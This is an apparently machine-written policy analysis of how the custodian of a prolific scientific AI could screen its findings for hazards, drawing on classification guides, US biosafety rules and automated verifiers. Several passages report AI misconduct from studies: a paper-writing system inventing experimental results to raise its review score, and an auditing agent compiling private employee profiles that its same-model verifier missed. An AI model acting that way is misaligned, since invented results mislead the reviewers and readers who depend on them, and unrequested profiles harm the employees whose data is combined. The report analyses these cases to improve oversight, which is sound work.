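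The verifier did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14 dangerous sequences, compared with 54 of 66 in the other fields. Fourteen cases are too few to be sure of the difference, but Swaminathan and colleagues suggest it arose because they had designed the verifier mainly around sequences that lead to making something physical. It missed some that gathered private data. In one, an agent auditing an institution's records combined a staff directory, a publication database and salary bands into profiles of employees. The verifier gave this sequence zero, the lowest possible score, and could do the same for a hazard with no precedent.

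### When the same model makes and judges a finding

SciTrace's verifier runs on the same model as the agent it checks, and the Scientist AI's guardrail would use the Predictor's own estimates of harm. If a model has not learned that a certain kind of molecule is toxic, a copy of it probably hasn't either, however carefully it reviews the finding.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, only 1% of hazards will get past both. If they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing and the rate stays at 10%. If both lack the knowledge to recognize the same 5% of hazards, and their other misses are independent, about 5.3% will get past both, more than five times the rate for fully independent reviewers.

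One argument for using the same model as the reviewer is that reviewing is a different task from discovery. A model looking for a better catalyst may never have considered how someone could misuse the result, while a copy told to look for misuse may notice at once. SciTrace's 63 catches support this. But GPT-4o decided which sequences were dangerous, so a danger it failed to recognize couldn't count as a miss. In the runs where GPT-4o was also the agent, the same model did the research, checked it and graded the result.

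The custodian can plant known hazards to measure how often the discoverer and the reviewer miss the same ones. If each misses 30 of 300, independent misses would overlap on about three. An overlap of 15 would be strong evidence of a common weakness. A reviewer from another company might share fewer of the discoverer's misses, but its developers probably trained it on much of the same text, and the custodian would have to trust that company with the most dangerous findings.

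#### AI reviewers of scientific quality

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe an AI system that writes machine-learning papers and then reviews them for quality. They tested its reviewer on human-written papers submitted to a 2025 conference, using the conference's decisions as the correct answers. The figures for human reviewers come from a 2021 experiment at a different conference.

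| Reviewer | Papers wrongly accepted | Papers wrongly rejected | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Human | 17% | 52% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a reviewer's success rates on good and bad papers. The AI's score matched the human reviewers' score, but the AI accepted about half the papers it should have rejected, while people rejected about half the papers they should have accepted. These rates are for judging quality, so they don't carry over to judging hazard. Still, a custodian who replaced people with a program of equal balanced accuracy could go from withholding too much to withholding too little without noticing.

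AI reviewers may also see only part of the evidence. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to improve on published machine-learning papers. When an AI reviewer asked for more experiments, the writing program often invented the results, and the review score went up. The reviewer could not detect this because it read only the manuscript, not the result files. Miyai and colleagues also found that some higher-scoring papers contained more false numbers and claims than the lower-scoring paper they had selected.

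A hazard reviewer that reads only manuscripts might withhold a paper because of a dangerous result that the writing program invented, or clear a paper that reports a failed experiment when the data show that the experiment worked. Miyai and colleagues recommend giving AI reviewers the code and data as well. A custodian would need to review those files anyway before publishing them, but they could be much longer than the paper.

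### The withheld findings as a target

The better the review works, the more useful its results are to a thief. Suppose 50 of the AI's 10,000 monthly findings are hazardous. Someone who stole a year's output would have to search 120,000 findings for the 600 hazardous ones. Someone who stole only the findings that the review withheld would get most of those 600, already separated from the rest.

Stolen secrets of this kind have caused harm before. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. About a month later, the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using one of them, even though Microsoft had already issued a patch.

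The records that make review more reliable would also help a thief. A list of dangerous combinations would show which withheld finding completes a method whose other parts are public. The Scientist AI could return the statements behind its estimates so that people could check them, but for a withheld finding those statements might explain how to cause the harm. A thief could also run a stolen copy of the scoring program on published papers and read the ones with the highest scores.

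People with access to the list could also leak it. If each reviewer had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 2% with 20 reviewers and 44% with the 571 needed to read everything.

The custodian could delete the hazardous findings. The AI could probably rediscover one if somebody needed it, so deletion would be a smaller loss than in an ordinary laboratory. But nobody could then correct the mistake if a finding had been wrongly withheld, or check whether a new finding repeats or completes a deleted one. A hash would prove that the deleted document had existed, but it wouldn't match a document that put the same idea in different words.

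Dividing the list by field would limit what one person could leak, since a virologist doesn't need to see the cryptography findings. But whoever checks for dangerous combinations would still need access to the whole list.

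## Reviewing fewer items: rules for whole classes, staged checks and slower output

If a custodian can't judge 10,000 findings a month one at a time, even with a program's help, it can try to make fewer judgments. Governments have long done this with class rules, which are decisions made once for a whole category and then applied to every member. The custodian could also screen questions before the AI answers them, apply a default outcome to whatever reviewers don't reach by a deadline, or have the AI produce less.

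### Classification guides

US officials make most of their secrecy decisions by following earlier ones. A few senior officials decide which types of information need protection, and many of them write their decisions into classification guides for everyone else to consult. If a guide says the amount of plutonium in a certain warhead is secret, an engineer who includes the figure in a test report marks the report secret, and an accountant who uses it in a cost estimate marks the estimate secret. Neither has to work out what a foreign weapons designer could do with the figure, because the expert who wrote the guide's entry has already done so.

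*Rethinking Classification* counted fewer than 5,400 officials with this authority in 1995, against an estimated three million people who could mark a document as classified. One guide entry could lead to thousands of later decisions. In the first half of the 1990s, people applying a guide or copying the markings on older documents made 94% of classification decisions, about 16 for each original decision.

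Guides multiply mistakes too. If reviewers judge 1,000 findings separately and are wrong 5% of the time, they make about 50 mistakes, but one wrong guide entry covering all 1,000 findings produces 1,000 mistakes. If harmless findings were withheld because of the entry, the custodian can correct it and publish them all. If dangerous findings were published, correcting the entry only helps with later findings.

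### Secret from the start, or open unless classified

Congress wrote a class rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act created the Restricted Data category that agencies had trouble recognizing in the 1990s. The category covers nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. Officials call such information "born classified". If a physicist worked out a better way to enrich uranium, the method would be classified immediately. The government relied on the Act when it went to court against *The Progressive*.

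The Act suits an overloaded reviewer because a backlog never makes it lawful to publish information on these subjects. But it burdens people outside the system. Scientists and environmental researchers complained that declassifying nuclear information was slow and expensive, and that officials ignored scientific progress and how much was already public.

For most other science, US policy has the opposite default. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985, keeps the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research here means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the work, and it should consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. It can't impose any lesser restriction unless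 a statute provides for one.

So the enrichment method is secret unless the Energy Department releases it, while a method for making a virus spread more easily is open unless somebody classifies it, even though the virus might kill more people. The difference comes from the law governing each subject, and neither rule requires anyone to assess the individual result. NSDD-189 also exposes the public to any dangerous result that an agency didn't foresee when it awarded the grant.

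### Lists of dangerous agents and experiments

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, biologists looked for something between these two defaults. In 2004, a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed extra scrutiny for seven kinds of experiment. The government's 2012 policy on dual-use research used a similar list of seven effects, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment. A project needed special oversight if it could reasonably be expected to have one of these effects and used any of 15 listed agents and toxins, including anthrax, plague and Ebola virus.

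Most of the sorting required only a quick check of whether a project used an agent on the list. A laboratory manager can tell in seconds whether a project uses plague bacteria, for example. An expert had to consider the seven effects only if the project used a listed agent.

The White House expanded the rules in 2024 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It replaced them two years later with the policy in force in late 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a change from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences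 of the research.

The new policy still contains a list, but only of outcomes. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of its seven categories to the Fink committee. They now apply to any biological agent, provided the work could also have serious consequences for society, which can include an information hazard. The government won't fund research that seeks one of the outcomes or has a "substantial risk" of producing it. It calls this dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects that merely "could potentially" produce one go through a staged check before they can get federal money:

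1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project might qualify.
2. If it might, the scientist and a group of at least five experts at the institution analyze the risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding it, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
4. A single outside body reviews these documents, ideally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.

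This process saves expert time because most projects should leave it at the first step. That makes the scientist's own statement the weakest point, since scientists want the money and may not recognize the danger. Agencies therefore check the statements, and the outside body may randomly audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

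### How class rules fail

A class rule can be too broad. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) objects that the new definitions are broad and that the line between "dangerous" and "potential" research is ambiguous. That line determines whether a project waits about 90 days or gets no money. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter controls, thinks the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

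A 2025 order led to the suspension of 40 projects that officials thought might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, and they remain suspended under the new policy. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). If these suspensions are mistakes, the scientists lose their projects and tuberculosis patients may lose a treatment, while the officials who defined the category lose very little.

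People also apply class rules to information the rules weren't meant to cover. *Rethinking Classification* describes officials who had authority to protect information about weapons systems and used it to classify information about the systems' logistics and administration.

Rules also go out of date, because people can apply them without rereading them. In the 1990s the Defense Department alone had more than 2,000 classification guides. Some agencies didn't update theirs regularly, some guides contradicted others, and some protected facts already public. The Energy Department's first review of all its classification policies, in the mid-1990s, took 13 months, and the draft report recommended declassifying several topics. If a scientific AI published thousands of findings a month, its custodian's guide would go out of date much faster than those agencies' guides did.

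The most serious failure for a scientific AI is a rule that omits a new hazard. The 2012 list of 15 agents included no coronavirus. The 2026 policy covers all agents, but it doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the agent. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. A private company's AI could therefore design a dangerous virus, and the company could publish the design, without breaking the policy.

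Broader wording can fill such gaps, but applying it takes the labor the rule was meant to save. Companies that make DNA to order face this problem. They have screened orders for resemblance to listed sequences, which a computer can do. From 13 October 2026, a federal standard was due to require them to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted less than two weeks before the deadline that the promised guidance had not appeared. Working out what an unfamiliar sequence does requires research. Similarly, a custodian's rule to "withhold anything that would help someone cause an epidemic" would never be out of date, but applying it would require case-by-case review.

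Class rules therefore work best for clearing findings in fields where hazards are hard to imagine, such as the history of astronomy. They are less useful for picking out dangerous findings near the frontier of research, where the categories are least settled.

### Approving questions before the AI answers them

The funding check in the US policy is similar to a custodian approving questions in advance. Stopping a question, unlike withholding its answer, leaves no dangerous document for anyone to steal. It also avoids the work of producing the answer.

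The number of questions would be hard to manage. At OpenAI's rate of about one published family of results for every eleven problems, 10,000 findings a month would come from about 107,500 questions. Spending one minute on each question would take almost two thirds of the 20 reviewers' time. They would still have to review the answers, since a harmless question can have a dangerous answer.

Under the US policy, scientists whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. This makes sense for an experiment that takes months, since the researcher may notice early signs of danger. An AI that answers a question in a few hours will probably finish before anyone could tell it to stop.

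A custodian could refuse whole subjects instead. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 findings concern viruses and contain 30 of the month's 50 hazards. If the custodian takes no questions about viruses, the 95% program has only 20 hazards to find and misses one, compared with two or three in the full set. But the world loses 470 harmless findings about viruses every month, including any that would have led to vaccines. Reviewers would still receive 493 flagged findings, more than the 350 they can read.

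The people who would have used those findings lose out, and the custodian has no way to measure how much. A panel can reread findings that were withheld, but not findings that were never produced because the question was refused.

### Deadlines, and which findings to review first

If reviewers can't get to every finding, the custodian has to decide whether to release the rest on a set date or hold them until someone reads them.

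The best order of review depends on whether unreviewed findings will be released or held. If they will be released anyway, reviewers should start with the riskiest. Under the assumptions used earlier for moving the program's threshold, reading the 345 highest-scoring findings would catch 46 of the 50 hazards. If the custodian holds unreviewed findings, reviewers should start with those that would do the most good, because the public will get only findings that have been reviewed. Starting with the riskiest would take up all the staff's time while the other 9,655 findings, nearly all harmless, stayed in the queue.

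The Public Interest Declassification Board made a similar argument about secret records. Under a 1995 order that made release at 25 years the default, agencies review records because of their age, so they give a file nobody wants as much attention as one historians have been requesting for years. The Board recommended choosing records by topic, according to public interest, and giving agencies that did so extra time for their other records.

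The order also shows that a deadline for release by default doesn't remove the work of review if the people responsible for the secrets are unwilling to release them unread. The government has declassified more than a billion pages since, but agencies kept reviewing line by line, so hardly any of those pages became public unread. In 2013 agencies declassified only 49% of the pages they reviewed under the order.

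A later deadline wouldn't help much either. If 10,000 findings arrive each month and the staff can read 350, they will read 3.5% of them whether the deadline is three months or three years, and the rest will just come out later. Extra time helps only if the danger fades in the meantime, as it does for a software flaw once users have installed the patch, or if the custodian uses the time to hire.

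All US biology projects that scientists and officials have identified as possibly dangerous are paused by default until the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The pause has no end date, so it puts no pressure on the people who could end it. One passage of the July policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The shorter deadline was 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still showed the research as paused and gave no NIH guidance.

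Releasing a dangerous finding unread could harm anyone, while holding findings back harms the people who would have used them, such as patients waiting for a drug. A custodian could choose the default by field, for example by releasing unread mathematics after a month and holding unread virology until someone reads it. This would limit each kind of harm to the fields where it is probably smallest, but it again relies on a rule for whole classes of findings.

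### Producing no faster than review allows

The custodian could also limit output to what its staff can review. NIH has set a similar limit on grant applications. Harvard Medical School reports that since September 2025 the agency has accepted no more than six a year from any one lead scientist, and that the same guidance excludes applications written largely by AI. Some maintainers of open-source software have asked Anthropic to send them reports more slowly.

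The 20 reviewers can keep up with 350 findings a month if they read every one, or about 6,400 if they read only those the 95% program flags. At 6,400 a month, the AI produces 3,600 fewer findings than it could, about 18 of which would have been hazardous.

Slowing down makes sense mainly when the custodian can't find the experts, because paying them to read the extra flagged findings would cost less than producing the findings in the first place. At the costs that Leech and colleagues estimated for OpenAI, those 3,600 findings would take between $360,000 and $3.6 million to produce, while reading the extra 195 flagged findings would cost about $156,000.

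That suggests setting a separate limit for each field. A custodian with the ten virologists of the earlier example could limit virology to the 175 findings a month that they can review and leave mathematics unlimited. This would reduce output by 325 findings a month instead of 3,600. The custodian would need to count findings rather than manuscripts, since a limit on manuscripts would tempt people to put several results in each.

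Slowing output reduces the custodian's income and prestige, and the public gets discoveries later. The public's benefit depends on what other AI developers do. If a rival's system makes the same dangerous discovery a month later and the rival publishes it, the first custodian's restraint has delayed publication by only a month. This objection applies to withholding too, but a custodian loses much less by withholding one dangerous finding than by giving up thousands of harmless ones, so competition will probably weaken a limit on output before it weakens withholding.

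### Combining the methods

Class rules and automated review work better together than alone. Clearing low-risk work in advance has some precedent. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research".

Suppose the custodian decides that 6,000 of its 10,000 monthly findings belong to classes safe enough to publish without review, and that these classes contain one of the 50 hazards. The 95% program then screens the other 4,000. It flags about 46.5 of their 49 hazards and about 197.5 harmless findings, 244 in all. The staff can read all of those and still have 106 of their 350 reviews left for a random audit of everything else.

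The backlog is gone, but between three and four hazards still get out each month, the one in the cleared classes and the two or three that the program misses. The audit covers only 106 of about 9,756 unread findings, so it should find a hazard about once every 27 months, even if the auditors recognize every hazard they see.

The least certain assumption is that the cleared classes contain only one hazard. The table changes that number and nothing else.

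| Hazards in the cleared classes | Findings flagged | Hazards released per month | Audit finds one about every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 244 | 3.5 | 27 months |
| 5 | 240 | 7 | 12 months |
| 10 | 236 | 12 | 7 months |
| 30 | 218 | 31 | 2 to 3 months |

In the last row the class rule is worthless, because the cleared classes are as dangerous as everything else. Yet the reviewers' work looks slightly better with each row, because they get fewer flags. The share of flags that are real hazards falls only gradually, from 19% in the first row to 16% in the third. The number of hazards released more than triples, but a custodian that watched its workload would have no reason to worry.

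A person or a system has to assign each finding to a class, and mislabeling four hazards a month would be enough to move from the first row to the second. For example, a result about how particles settle in still air might be put in a cleared physics class even though it would also help someone spread a toxin.

If the custodian used all 106 of its spare monthly reviews on the cleared classes, then by the 3/n limit it would need 17 months without finding a hazard to be confident that the classes contain fewer than ten a month. To be equally confident that they contain fewer than one a month, it would need 14 years. A bigger audit would help, but auditing 25% of the unread findings, the most that the US policy allows for its own audits, would require about 2,440 reviews a month, seven times what the staff can do.

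The custodian would prevent more harm by using the spare reviews to lower the program's threshold than by using them for the audit. If the program flagged 350 of the 4,000 findings instead of 244, it would miss about 1.5 hazards instead of 2.5, assuming the same bell curves as before. The total released would fall from about 3.5 a month to 2.5, whereas the audit prevents about one release every two years. But only the audit gives the custodian some chance of discovering that its class rule is wrong, as in the third row of the table.

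Hiring 12 more reviewers would avoid part of this choice. The custodian could then drop the class rule, run the program on all 10,000 findings and read all 545 that it flags. It would release 2.5 hazards a month without trusting any class, but would have almost no time left for audits. The class rule becomes more valuable as output grows. With the class rule, the original 20 reviewers could keep up with about 14,300 findings a month if they gave up the audit, but about five hazards would then be released each month.
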